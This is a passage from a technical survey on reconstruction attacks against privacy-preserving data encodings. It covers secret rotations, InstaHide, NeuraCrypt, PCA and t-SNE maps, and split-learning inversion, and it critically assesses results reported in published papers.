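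How much this reveals depends on how well X predicts Y. Segalini and colleagues show that the model beats the midpoint guess on new records exactly when its error in estimating E[Y | X] is smaller than the improvement over that guess from knowing E[Y | X] perfectly. For records it already holds, the provider can also use the noisy values, clipped to the valid range, because they retain details about Y that X does not explain.

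The score of 0.05 probably overstates what the attack reveals about individual records. For this test, the provider also received the mean and standard deviation used to rescale the data, which is more information than a range. The midpoint guess was also very easy to beat on Heartbeat. The average of two leaked series was over a thousand times more accurate, so a model that had learned only the typical value would have scored close to 0.

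### Known distributions

PCA cannot help when the data vary equally in every direction. Suppose each record has two independent attributes, both spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the records fill a square when plotted. A secret rotation tilts the square. PCA finds no direction that stands out, but anyone can see from the edges how far the square has turned.

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this kind of clue in any number of dimensions. It assumes that the encoded columns are mixtures of independent attributes. Such mixtures tend to look more like a bell curve than the attributes do, so ICA looks for the directions in which the data look least like one. If the attributes all have Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions with equal spread, the cloud is round and looks the same after any rotation. ICA therefore requires that at most one attribute be Gaussian.

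Even when ICA works, it doesn't determine the order or scale of the attributes. The tilted square could be turned back in eight ways, counting reflections, and all fit equally well. Giannella and colleagues report that earlier researchers doubted ICA as an attack for this reason, and because real attributes are rarely independent; weight and blood pressure, for instance, tend to rise together.

Knowledge of the distributions removes the ambiguity. *Geometric Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Outsourced Data Mining* (Chen and Liu, 2011) evaluated a secret rotation combined with a shift and noise against attackers with different levels of knowledge. In the ICA version, as Segalini and colleagues describe it, the attacker rescales each recovered component using the known minimum and maximum, then matches it to an attribute by the shape of its distribution. Length of stay has a long tail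 of patients who remain for months, while age does not, so the provider can tell which component is which. National health statistics would often be enough to make this match.

Chen and Liu concluded that their method could give satisfactory privacy. The score of 0.61 for an adapted version shows that resistance to ICA does not imply resistance to a simpler attack that needs less knowledge. The score does not directly contradict their conclusion, because the two papers encode different kinds of data and measure privacy differently.

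### Reference records without pairs

A provider may hold auxiliary data, such as records from another hospital with similar patients. Liu, Giannella and Kargupta (2006), in *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, used such data to find the secret matrix M. If the original records have covariance matrix Σ, the encoded ones have covariance MΣMᵀ. The principal directions of the encoded data are therefore the original directions multiplied by M, and the variance along each is unchanged. The provider computes the principal directions of its auxiliary data and of the encoded data, matches them in order of variance, and calculates M from the matched pairs.

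Each direction again has an arbitrary sign, so n attributes leave 2ⁿ candidates. With 16 attributes there are 65,536, few enough for a computer to decode the data under each one and compare the result with the sample. Two directions with nearly the same variance are a harder problem, because a small sample may put them in the wrong order or blend them. Giannella and colleagues note that the attack needs a moderately large sample drawn from the same distribution as the secret data, and would be very inaccurate with a handful of records.

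Another approach matches clouds of points instead of a few directions. If the provider knew which reference record corresponded to which encoded record, it could put them in the same order in two tables, A and B, and find the orthogonal matrix W that minimises ‖AW − B‖². This is the *Procrustes problem*, and it has a direct solution. If the provider knew W instead, it could find the best matching between the records. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (Grave, Joulin and Berthet, 2018) presents an algorithm for aligning word embeddings in different languages. It searches for both the matching and W by improving each in turn.

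Champion, Thebaud and colleagues (2021), in *On the Invertibility of a Voice Privacy System Using Embedding Alignment*, measured how much the pairing adds. They attacked a system that disguises a speaker's voice. The system represents the voice as a vector of 512 numbers, finds the 200 least similar vectors in a pool of other speakers, averages 100 of those chosen at random, and generates speech in the resulting voice. They approximated the mapping from original to disguised vectors with a rotation, though it isn't one. They counted a success when the undisguised vector nearest to the decoded one came from the right speaker. They tested the 20 women separately from the 20 men, so guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

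| Attacker's voice-vector model | Pairing known: women / men | Pairing unknown: women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary speech | 30.5% / 50.0% | 24.1% / 39.4% |
| Retrained on disguised speech | 59.8% / 60.0% | 57.4% / 61.4% |

With the better model, knowing the pairs made almost no difference. However, this attacker could run the disguising system on its own recordings, so it was not query-free. Its two sets of vectors also came from the same 438 recordings, with only the correspondence removed, which made them much easier to align than the records of two different hospitals. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that hiding which record is which gives little protection once the attacker has the records themselves.

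### Known pairs

With known pairs the provider can solve for the secret matrix directly. Take records with two attributes, and suppose the provider learns that (1, 0) encodes to (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying M by (1, 0) gives its first column, so that column is (0.6, 0.8). The second column must have length 1 and be at right angles to the first, which leaves two possibilities:

- (−0.8, 0.6), which makes M a rotation;
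- (0.8, −0.6), which makes M a reflection.

The provider wants to decode (−1, 7). It can undo an orthogonal matrix by multiplying the encoded record entry by entry with each column and adding up the products. The first attribute is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 7 = 5 for both the rotation and the reflection. The second is (−0.8) × (−1) + 0.6 × 7 = 5 for the rotation, but −5 for the reflection, whose second column has the opposite signs.

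A second known pair determines M. If (0, 2) encodes to (−1.6, 1.2), the second column of M is half of that, (−0.8, 0.6), so M is the rotation and the record is (5, 5).

The provider may not need the second pair. If the attributes are days in hospital and number of procedures, neither can be negative, which rules out (5, −5). When only a few candidates are left, weak knowledge such as a value range can replace much stronger knowledge such as a known pair.

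With n attributes, n independent pairs determine M, and n − 1 leave two candidates. With fewer pairs, the provider can still exactly recover the part of each record that is a combination of the known records. It can learn only the remainder's length, d, which it computes from the encoded record because M preserves lengths. If it guesses a direction for the remainder, its error is at most 2d. Because the provider knows d, it can tell which records it decodes well, and a patient whose record resembles a combination of the known ones is exposed long before the provider has n pairs.

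The attack by Giannella and colleagues uses this to compute, for each encoded record, the probability that a matrix chosen at random from those remaining would decode it to within a given error. It then targets the record with the highest probability. On a dataset of 18,668 records with 16 attributes, four known records were enough to decode a target to within 15% with certainty, and to within 7% with probability above 0.8. On artificial data with 100 attributes, the probability of decoding the target to within 15% jumped from near 0 to near 1 at around 60 known records. These figures describe the attacker's best target, and the typical record was safer.

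Their attacker also had to work out the pairs. It knew some original records but not their encodings, and found the encodings by comparing lengths and distances. In the example above, (1, 0) has length 1 and (0, 2) has length 2. Among the encoded records (0.6, 0.8), (−1.6, 1.2) and (−1, 7), only the first has length 1 and only the second has length 2, so the provider can work out both pairs. On the 16-attribute dataset with four known records, the attack took less than 30 seconds. If the owner also adds the same secret shift to every record, the lengths change but the distances don't. The attacker can then subtract one known record from the others and proceed as before, but needs one more known record.

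Giannella and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get such records if a small group of patients pooled their data, since patients know their own data and know that it is in the dataset.

### Pairs against larger and nonlinear encodings

Modern embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested whether an attacker needs as many known pairs as there are dimensions. They studied vector databases that give each group of authorised users, such as a hospital's psychiatry or cardiology department, a different secret transformation of the embeddings. The attacker was a user who colluded with the database host to obtain another group's pairs. An attack counted as successful if it recovered the embeddings well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the top ten search results.

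The attack took 200 to 400 pairs, whether the embeddings had 384, 768 or 1,024 dimensions. Text embeddings don't use all their dimensions equally, and in the largest model, 291 directions held 90% of the variation. Two of the schemes also added noise, and one of those also added a nonlinear step. This limited the accuracy of the reconstruction, with the overlap in search results levelling off at 86% to 93%, but the number of pairs needed stayed about the same. Combining two schemes did not help either. The same method needed 300 pairs to learn the map for untransformed embeddings, so the secret keys added little or nothing to the number of pairs an attacker needed.

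The separate keys also created a new leak that the host could exploit without any known pairs. It clustered the stored vectors and recovered each document's group almost perfectly, because embeddings from one model tend to gather around a common average and each key moves that average to a different place. The host couldn't read the psychiatric notes this way, but once it had identified one document in their cluster, it could tell which documents were psychiatric notes.

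Learned encoders are also vulnerable to known pairs. Segalini and colleagues leaked all the windows from two FingerMovements series, together with their SiloFuse encodings, and trained a decoder on them. The normalised error on other series fell to 0.12. Guessing the average of the leaked series gave an error of about 0.85, so most of the reduction came from learning to invert the encoder. With 128 leaked series, the decoder's error was about 0.02.

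### InstaHide: no pairs needed

InstaHide is an encoding for training image classifiers. It has no lasting key. For each encoded image, the owner takes two private images and several public ones and blends them pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1. The owner then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixels. The released label blends the private images' labels with the same weights. If a healthy lung has weight 0.3 and a lung with pneumonia has weight 0.2, the label is 0.3 healthy and 0.2 pneumonia. Training needs many such blends, so each private image appears in dozens of them.

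Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, broke it as follows:

1. They took the absolute value of every pixel, which removes the random sign flips.
2. They trained a neural network to recognise whether two encodings share a private image. The method is public, so they could make unlimited training examples from their own images. The network was right 91% of the time.
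3. They used its answers to sort the encodings into groups, one for each private image.
4. They read the blending weights from the labels, treated the public images as noise, and solved for the private images that best explained all the encodings together.

InstaHide's designers published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 secret images. Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly identical versions of all 100 in under an hour. They needed the algorithm, some ordinary photographs for practice and many encodings of each secret image. They had no original images, known pairs or access to the owner's encoder.

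Carlini and colleagues found that blending in more images makes the scheme less safe, contrary to what its designers had argued, because the sum of many unrelated images behaves more like simple noise, which step 4 handles well. Releasing only one encoding per image stops this attack, but they built another for that case. It needs the complete set of public images used for blending, so that the attacker can find the ones in each blend and subtract them. In a test with three public images per blend, it identified all three 69% of the time.

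Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, then found that an owner could easily defeat the original attack by using data augmentation, a common training practice that randomly alters images, before blending the images. They still recovered private images from this version, using one network to find encodings of the same image and another to merge them.

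### NeuraCrypt: the originals without the pairing

NeuraCrypt uses the same secret network for all of a hospital's images, so an attacker can't make practice encodings with the hospital's key but can make them with random keys of its own. *NeuraCrypt is not private* describes an attack on the public challenge from Yala and colleagues, in which the attacker receives the original X-rays and their encodings in scrambled order and must match each X-ray to its encoding.

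The researchers generated many random encoders and trained a network to judge whether an image patch and an encoded patch belong together. The network reached up to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining its judgements across all the patches of an image raised accuracy to more than 95%. But each X-ray has thousands of wrong candidates and only one right one, and the first matching was correct for only about 2% of images.

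They then improved it in stages. NeuraCrypt adds a fixed signal to each patch position before shuffling the patches, and enough of that signal survives in the encoding that they could undo most of the shuffling. This made the comparison more reliable and raised the share of correct matches to about half. Further rounds correctly matched all 14,643 X-rays in the challenge, in under six hours on one machine. They could also use the matched images to train a copy of the secret encoder. They calculate that about 60 pairs would be enough to determine the encoder, because each pair supplies half a million numbers and the encoder has roughly 30 million parameters.

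Yala and colleagues replied that the attack solves the wrong problem, because a provider that already has every original X-ray has no reason to decode the encodings. They argued that the realistic adversary has the encodings and some X-rays from elsewhere, and that their second challenge, which poses that problem, was still unsolved. The attackers answered that cryptographers reject any cipher that fails when the adversary knows some of the originals, since attacks only get better. They also pointed out that a hospital cannot recall a published dataset.

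Yala and colleagues are right on the narrow point. The published attack does not work from encodings alone, as the attackers say, so it doesn't show that the provider in this setting could read the X-rays. But 60 pairs is a small number for a dataset meant to stay secret for decades. Sixty patients could supply them from copies of their own scans, if they could also identify the matching encodings. Yala and colleagues also say they had already shown that knowing the distribution of the images is enough to break simpler, linear encoders.

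### Why useful encodings keep these clues

Each of these encodings stays useful because it preserves some relationship in the data. A rotation preserves distances, SiloFuse preserves the main direction of variation, and additive noise preserves the correlation with the public inputs. These relationships have no units or names, so the provider can learn little about any patient from them alone. Background knowledge lets the provider connect them to real values. A range sets the scale, a known distribution identifies an attribute, and a known pair fixes the orientation.

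Carlini and colleagues proved a version of this for encoders that treat each record separately. They showed that if an encoding is useful for many tasks, an attacker can usually tell which of two known records it came from. Suppose the same encoded data can be used to train models that predict, with some accuracy, the answers to many unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient smokes, has diabetes or has had surgery. Two different patients will differ on many of the answers, so an attacker who trains all the models can usually match a given encoding to the right patient.

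In the proof, the attacker has access to the encoder and uses it to produce training data for its models. *NeuraCrypt is not private* extends the result to encoders with a secret key, but only for an attacker that can request encodings of its choice. Neither result rules out a useful encoding that withstands a provider that cannot query the encoder and has no known pairs. But they imply that the privacy of such an encoding would depend on the provider never obtaining query access or known pairs.

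## Dimensionality reduction when the attacker knows all the other records

Hospitals and researchers often publish a scatter plot or a file of coordinates in which each patient is one point and similar patients are close together. A *dimensionality reduction* method produces these coordinates by replacing the hundreds of numbers in each patient's record with two or three. Most of these methods fit the transformation to the dataset itself, so an attacker who wants to rerun them needs the other records rather than query access.

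*Investigating Privacy Leakage in Dimensionality Reduction Methods via Reconstruction Attack* (Lumbut and Ponnoprat, 2024) tests six methods against an informed adversary, who knows every record except the target.

| Method | What it tries to preserve | Random step |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | The directions of greatest variation | None |
| Isomap | Distances measured along chains of neighbouring records | None |
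| Sparse random projection | All distances, roughly | A random matrix, mostly zeros |
| Multidimensional scaling (MDS) | All distances, as closely as possible | Starting positions |
| t-SNE | Which records are close neighbours | Starting positions |
| UMAP | The network of close neighbours | Starting positions, and sampling during the fit |

PCA and Isomap use linear algebra, so the same data always give the same map. MDS, t-SNE and UMAP start with a rough layout and move the points step by step until the fit stops improving, so two runs on the same data can produce different maps. Unlike these methods, sparse random projection uses a matrix that does not depend on the records.

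Whether a method is random depends partly on the software. Classical MDS, an older version of MDS, needs no random start, and with straight-line distances it produces the same map as PCA. A hospital that reports using "MDS" could therefore have used either a random or a non-random method.

### An attack built from reruns

The released map has two numbers for each of the n patients. Besides the map, the algorithm and the other n − 1 records, the adversary has a public collection of similar records, and it knows which point on the map is the target's. The attack adapts a method that Balle and colleagues developed for trained classifiers:

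1. Take one public record and put it in the target's place among the known records.
2. Run the reduction on this dataset, which gives 2n numbers.
3. Save those numbers together with the public record that produced them.
4. Repeat for every public record.
5. Train a neural network to work out the public record from the 2n numbers.
6. Feed the network the real map, and take its output as the guess.

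The network has separate inputs for the target's two coordinates and for the 2n − 2 coordinates of everyone else. The second input can be useful even though the attacker already knows those people's records, because adding a record can move all the other points, and how they move depends on the record added.

Lumbut and Ponnoprat ran the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, and on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They divided the images into 4,000 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, and varied the number of known records from 9 to 999. With 199 known records, the mean squared errors on MNIST were:

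| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| PCA | 0.037 |
| Isomap | 0.055 |
| MDS | 0.074 |
| t-SNE | 0.074 |
| UMAP | 0.079 |
| Sparse random projection | 0.082 |

They concluded that the attack works against PCA and Isomap and fails against the four methods with random initialisation. They did not report a baseline for an attacker who ignores the map, but on MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, submitting the average digit every time gives an error of about 0.067. The attack reduced that error by nearly half against PCA and by less than a fifth against Isomap. Against the other four methods, its error was higher than that of submitting the average.

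A reconstruction with an error of 0.037 is still not a close copy. Balle and colleagues' baseline, the most similar image the adversary already had, gave an error of 0.0232, though with a different pool of images. Every method reconstructed X-rays less well than digits.

### How the other points give the target away

Two coordinates are not enough to describe an arbitrary image. *LCIP* (2026), which develops ways to turn map positions back into images, notes that such inverse projections always produce a surface-like structure in the space of possible images, so whatever lies off that surface is lost. For MNIST, the usual way of decoding two PCA coordinates leaves an error of about 0.056, well above the network's 0.037. Some of the improvement may come from learning what digits look like, but the informed adversary also has information that an ordinary inverse projection lacks.

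A small case shows how it works. Suppose a hospital has five patients with two measurements each, recorded as differences from a normal value, and releases one PCA coordinate per patient. The attacker knows four of the patients:

| Patient | Measurements | Released coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | −4.4 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −0.6 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −1.8 |
| Target | unknown | 4.8 |

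Patients 1 and 2 differ by 8 in the first measurement and by 6.4 on the map, so the first measurement has weight 0.8. Patients 3 and 4 differ by 2 in the second measurement and by 1.2 on the map, which gives a weight of 0.6. The PCA direction is therefore (0.8, 0.6). The four known patients vary mostly in the first measurement and would have given (1, 0) on their own, so the target's record must have tilted the direction.

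The known patients' measurements average (0, 0) and their coordinates average −1.2. The target's coordinate is 6 higher than that average, so the target's measurements (a, b) satisfy 0.8a + 0.6b = 6. Many pairs of values fit this equation, but only (3, 6) would also have produced the direction (0.8, 0.6). The attacker therefore recovers both measurements exactly, even though the hospital released only one number for the target.

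The general formula is

z = μ + n(σw − Sw) / ((n − 1)t).

Here z is the target's record, μ is the average of the known records, and S is their scatter matrix, the sum of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over those records. The direction is w, σ is the sum of the squared released coordinates, and t is the target's coordinate minus the average of the other coordinates. In the example, σ is 50 and t is 6.

When there are more attributes than known records, the attacker cannot fully determine w, but it can still recover the part of z − μ that is a combination of the differences between known records. For MNIST, 199 known digits would cover most of a typical image, so an attacker using this formula would probably do much better than the neural network's 0.037. That score therefore understates what a PCA map can reveal to an informed adversary.

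The attacker needs precise coordinates to use the formula, because one record among hundreds moves the others only slightly. A file that gives the coordinates to many decimal places would be precise enough. A printed scatter plot would probably be too imprecise, although it would still show the target's own position.

### Whether randomness protects the target

Random starting positions make this attack harder because each rerun may produce a different layout. One t-SNE run may put the sevens on the left and the next may put them at the top, so the network trains on thousands of maps that don't line up with each other or with the real one. Balle and colleagues had the same problem when their adversary did not know a classifier's random starting weights, and training the attack on 500 reruns per target did not help.

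That is good evidence against the rerun attack, but weaker evidence that the maps are private. Random numbers in software come from a *seed*, a starting number that fixes all the later ones, and Balle and colleagues warn that a seed written into public code would reveal them. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results, and they tend to pick small whole numbers. An informed adversary could try thousands of seeds and keep the one that best reproduces the known records' positions.

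The adversary may not need to rerun anything, because it knows the other n − 1 records and sees the real output for each. Against sparse random projection, it can use these input-output pairs to solve for the secret matrix, as with the secret rotations. The matrix then gives two equations for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, far too few to reconstruct it. The image is protected because the owner released only two numbers, and keeping the matrix secret adds little. An owner who released several hundred numbers per image would have much less protection with the same kind of random matrix.

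Known pairs also help against t-SNE and UMAP. In *UnProjection*, Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021) trained a network on pairs of images and their positions in one fixed map, then used it to reconstruct unseen images from their positions. They designed it for exploring data, not as an attack. On MNIST with t-SNE, the best networks had a mean absolute error of about 0.062 per pixel, compared with 0.13 for an all-black image. The reconstructions were blurrier than the originals but kept their main visual features.

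Random initialisation did not hinder the attack here, because every training pair came from the same run. But the networks trained on 5,250 to 42,000 images, whereas Lumbut and Ponnoprat's adversary knew at most 999. For a small dataset, the shortage of training pairs could protect the target more than the randomness does. An informed adversary could also combine the two approaches by rotating each rerun to fit the known records' real positions before training on it. This would remove some of the differences between runs, but t-SNE can also rearrange whole clusters, and rotation would not undo that.

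### Adding noise to the map

Lumbut and Ponnoprat also tested additive noise as a defence against an attacker who knew 99 records, with standard deviations from 2 to 32. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the first two PCA coordinates of MNIST images have standard deviations of about 2, so even the weakest noise tested would be about as large as the spread of the images. Much weaker noise would hide the small movements of the other points.

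The test also favoured the defender because the networks had trained on clean maps. An attacker who knew that the hospital added noise would add similar noise to the training examples, and the network could learn to rely on the information that survived. A fair test of the defence would use an attack trained this way and measure how useful the noisy map still was to its intended users.

### Attackers who know only part of the data

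The informed adversary is most realistic when the dataset is tiny. For example, one doctor may treat nine of the ten patients in a study of a rare disease. A cloud provider that receives the map of a large hospital's patients will know far fewer of them.

Kwatra and Torra (2023), in *Data Reconstruction Attack Against Principal Component Analysis*, assumed an attacker who knows roughly how the records are distributed. It intercepts PCA's directions, written as a matrix V with one column per direction. It does not receive the patients' coordinates, so it has less to work with than the owner of a map would give away. The attack has two steps. A generative model called CTGAN first produces synthetic records X_syn that resemble the real ones, and the attacker then projects them onto the stolen directions and back:

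X̂ = X_syn V Vᵀ.

They tested it on heart disease records (270 people, 13 attributes), mushroom descriptions (8,124 records, 112 attributes) and a9a, a version of US census data (32,561 people, 123 attributes). They counted a numerical value as recovered if its relative error was within a chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 50%, accuracy was roughly 10% to 30% on the heart data and 55% to 85% on a9a, depending on the number of directions. Training CTGAN on 10% of the original records worked about as well as training it on all of them.

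These figures are weak evidence of what the directions leak. The heart data has 13 attributes, and some of the tests used all 13 directions. In those tests, V Vᵀ is the identity matrix, so the formula returns the synthetic records unchanged, and all the accuracy comes from CTGAN, which had trained on real records. In a9a, the attributes are yes-or-no columns, and only about 14 are "yes" for a typical person, so answering "no" every time would be right for almost 89% of the entries.

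The attack became less accurate when the owner used differentially private PCA, which adds noise while computing the directions. The original directions may have helped the attacker, or projecting good synthetic records onto the noisy directions may have made the records worse. In the second case, the attacker should have skipped the projection.

### When shared reference records leak

An attacker could more plausibly get partial knowledge through a partner. *Nonlinear Data Integration via Kernel Methods for Data Collaboration Analysis* (Suetake, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme in which several hospitals each reduce the dimensionality of their own records with a private method and send the results, with the labels, to an outside analyst. Each hospital's coordinates have a different meaning, so the hospitals also share an *anchor dataset* of reference records. Each hospital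 reduces the anchors with its own method, and the analyst uses the results to convert all the hospitals' data to a common form.

The analyst must never see the original anchors. If one hospital passes them on, the analyst gains known pairs for every hospital. With enough pairs, the analyst can fully recover a linear reduction, as with the secret rotations.

A test of a smaller leak used ten parties holding 100 images each. The analyst obtained 300 original anchors, all images of the digits zero, one and two, and tried to reconstruct images of the digits three to nine. A repeat of the test used Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, and again leaked three of the ten classes. The three attacks were linear regression, a small neural network, and a method that estimates the reduction as a matrix and inverts it. A separate classifier then labelled the reconstructed images, and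 *reconstruction accuracy* was the share it labelled correctly. The figures show the best attack's accuracy in each case, by how many numbers each party released per image.

| Reduction method | MNIST, 4 numbers | MNIST, 64 numbers | Fashion-MNIST, 4 numbers | Fashion-MNIST, 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 26.7% | 83.4% | 21.1% | 68.7% |
| Kernel PCA | 18.8% | 68.4% | 14.2% | 45.4% |
| UMAP | 14.3% | 15.3% | 15.1% | 18.9% |

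Kernel PCA is a nonlinear version of PCA that works from similarities between records. When each image was reduced to 16 numbers, the attacks on PCA were already correct 63.2% of the time on MNIST and 55.7% on Fashion-MNIST. The attacks on kernel PCA were correct 54.0% and 32.6% of the time, and those on UMAP were correct 22.0% of the time on Fashion-MNIST. Always giving the same one of the seven possible answers would score 14.3%, so the attacks on UMAP revealed little about the images.

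UMAP's resistance to inversion came with lower accuracy at the larger sizes. With 64 numbers per MNIST image, the final model classified 85.9% of test images correctly after PCA and 59.8% after UMAP. With 4 numbers, however, UMAP gave higher accuracy than PCA (45.7% against 39.4%) and was harder to invert.

Reconstruction accuracy is an odd measure of privacy for this scheme because the analyst already has the labels. For an image labeled seven, the analyst could submit any typical seven and be counted as successful without using the released data. Accuracy still gives a rough idea of image quality, since the attacks did not use the labels. But it cannot distinguish a copy of one person's handwriting from a generic digit, and Suetake and colleagues observe that the Fashion-MNIST reconstructions tended to keep the look of a class and lose the details of the individual item.

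The low scores for UMAP also depend on which anchors leaked. UMAP tends to put different digits in separate clusters, so an attacker with only zeros, ones and twos has no examples from the clusters it needs to decode. Espadoto and colleagues had far more examples, covering every digit. Suetake and colleagues accept that a colluding party could leak the whole anchor dataset, which here contained 100 images of each class. They leave stronger attacks as an open problem.

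## Cloud providers that run the later layers: inversion without queries

In split inference, the provider receives the activations v = f(x) of the chest-pain patient's X-ray and runs the remaining layers, h. If the provider knows none of the hospital's other records, it cannot attack the way an informed adversary attacks a PCA map. But it has h, which works only with activations like those f produces.

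Zecheng He and colleagues showed in 2019 that the intermediate outputs sent to a cloud provider can be enough to recover an input image. They built one attack for each setting in their threat model: white-box, black-box and query-free.

### Three ways to run the encoder backwards

An attacker that knows the parameters can search for the input. It starts from a plain grey image, runs it through f, measures how far the result is from v, and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent to close the gap. Many images can give nearly the same activations, so He and colleagues added a penalty on *total variation*, the amount by which neighbouring pixels differ:

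x̂ = argminₓ ‖f(x) − v‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ (|xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ|² + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|²)^(β/2).

With β = 1, the penalty favours images with smooth regions and sharp edges. Its weight λ should be larger at deeper splits, where the activations constrain the pixels less. In the journal version of the study, He and colleagues set λ to zero for every split before the first *fully connected* layer (one in which every output depends on every input), so the activations alone were enough at those splits.

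An attacker with query access doesn't need f itself. It submits m images of its own, records the activations, and trains an *inverse network* r to turn activations back into images:

r = argmin (1/m) Σᵢ ‖r(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖².

Reconstructing a new record then takes one pass through r, compared with 500 to 5,000 steps of the pixel search.

The query-free attacker has h and some labelled images (xᵢ, yᵢ) of the right kind. It puts an untrained substitute encoder f̂ in front of h, keeps h fixed, and trains f̂ until the joined network classifies the images correctly:

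f̂ = argmin (1/m) Σᵢ CrossEntropy(h(f̂(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

Cross-entropy is a standard loss that is low when the network gives the right label a high probability. The attacker then runs the pixel search on f̂ as if it were f.

### What each kind of knowledge was worth

He and colleagues attacked two small classifiers. One had two convolutional layers and classified MNIST digits. The other had six and sorted CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs, into ten classes of animals and vehicles. The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions by the number of convolutional layers on the device. "Similar images" means images from the same distribution as the training set.

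| What the attacker has | MNIST, 1 layer | MNIST, 2 layers | CIFAR-10, 1 layer | CIFAR-10, 4 layers | CIFAR-10, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Queries with similar images | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Queries with random noise | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| No queries, similar images, known structure | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
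| No queries, similar images, guessed structure | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Query access helped the attacker about as much as knowing the parameters. With neither, the attack still scored above the 0.3 threshold on MNIST, though only barely in the hardest case, and scored well below it on CIFAR-10 once the device ran four layers itself.

The attacker gained little from having the exact training images. With four layers on the device and a known structure, the query-free attacker scored 0.18 with those images and 0.17 with similar ones. The distribution of the images mattered much more. An attacker that could query the device's layers scored 0.68 with similar images but 0.29 with random noise. Knowing the structure mattered most at the first CIFAR-10 layer, where a wrong guess cut the score from 0.91 to 0.16. At four layers, an attacker with the training images scored higher with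 the wrong structure (0.27) than with the right one (0.18), but both attacks had failed, so the difference means little.

He et al. advise owners to train on data whose distribution the attacker does not know. A hospital training on chest X-rays can't really follow this advice, because anyone can download similar images.

The query-free attack looks even weaker when measured by pixel error. Guessing a plain grey square for every CIFAR-10 photograph would give a mean squared error of about 0.064 on pixel values from 0 to 1, or a PSNR of about 12 decibels. With four layers on the device, the query-free reconstructions scored 11.3 to 12.7 decibels, so they probably contained almost no information about the pictures. The attacker with the parameters scored 19.5 decibels.

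On MNIST, guessing the average digit for every image gives a PSNR of about 11.7 decibels, while the query-free reconstructions from the second layer scored only 8.0 to 9.6. The reconstructed digits may still have been legible, because PSNR is very sensitive to brightness. But the journal version counts an image as recognisable if its PSNR exceeds 10 decibels or its SSIM exceeds 0.3, so an attacker who ignored the activations and always submitted the average digit would pass.

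### Why correct labels are a weak guide to the encoder

On CIFAR-10, the substitute encoder that scored 0.17 had been trained only with labels. When He and colleagues instead trained a substitute on queried pairs of images and activations, it scored 0.69 with four layers on the device, as good as the real encoder. Using a substitute therefore did not in itself cause the failure.

A substitute encoder can fit the labels as well as the real one and still invert records wrongly. Suppose a record consists of a patient's age and number of earlier admissions, and the real encoder passes both on unchanged. The provider's layer predicts a readmission whenever the two add up to more than 60. A substitute that swaps the two numbers leads to the same prediction for every patient, so its loss is just as low. But if the provider uses it to invert (70, 2), the provider reconstructs a 2-year-old with 70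 earlier admissions instead of a 70-year-old with 2.

The provider could catch this mistake by checking the first number in the activations it receives. That number is often above 50, while the first number from the substitute is rarely above 10.

Comparing distributions can't catch every mistake. It would miss the swap if both attributes had the same distribution, just as several rotations and reflections fit the tilted square equally well. Photographs have fewer such symmetries. The obvious one is left-right mirroring, but a substitute made of a few convolutional layers cannot mirror an image, because each position in its output depends only on the nearby part of the input.

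### Attacks that watch the training

Most later work on query-free attacks concerns *split learning*, in which the client and the server train f and h together by exchanging activations and gradients, as the parties in VFL do. In the standard version, the server also holds the labels. The secret records are the training images. The server sees each image's activations many times, but the encoder keeps changing during training.

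*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) assumes that the server knows only the encoder's structure. The server searches for both an image x̂ and the parameters of an encoder f̂, so that f̂(x̂) is close to the activations v. This search has far too many solutions, because a wrong image and a wrong encoder can together produce the right activations. In later tests on CIFAR-10, the reconstructed images were unrecognisable.

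*PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) drops the assumption about structure. The server uses its own labelled images to train a "pseudo-client" that works with h. This is close to the query-free attack of He and colleagues, except that the pseudo-client learns alongside h at each stage of training.

Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, tried a similar attack and found that it failed at deep splits. Their substitute classified the server's images well, and a decoder trained on its activations restored those images accurately, but the same decoder produced poor images from the client's activations. They therefore added a *discriminator* D₁, a network that estimates the probability that a set of activations came from the real encoder. In the resulting attack, SDAR, the substitute minimises

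CrossEntropy(h(f̂(x′)), y′) − λ₁ log D₁(f̂(x′)),

where x′ and y′ are the server's own images and labels. The second term is small when D₁ rates the substitute's activations as real. The decoder r minimises

‖r(f̂(x′)) − x′‖² − λ₂ log D₂(r(v)),

where D₂ estimates the probability that an image reconstructed from the client's activations is a real photograph.

Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR on ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image classifier, with 15 of the layers on the client's side. On CIFAR-10, SDAR's mean squared error was 0.021. PCAT's was 0.057, only slightly better than the grey square's 0.064. Nearly all of SDAR's improvement came from comparing the activations, since its error rose to 0.058 without D₁ but only to 0.023 without D₂. The error rose to 0.026 when the substitute had a different structure, and to 0.030 when the server had only a twentieth as many images as the client. The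 tests favoured the attack in one respect, because the server's images came from the same collection as the client's.

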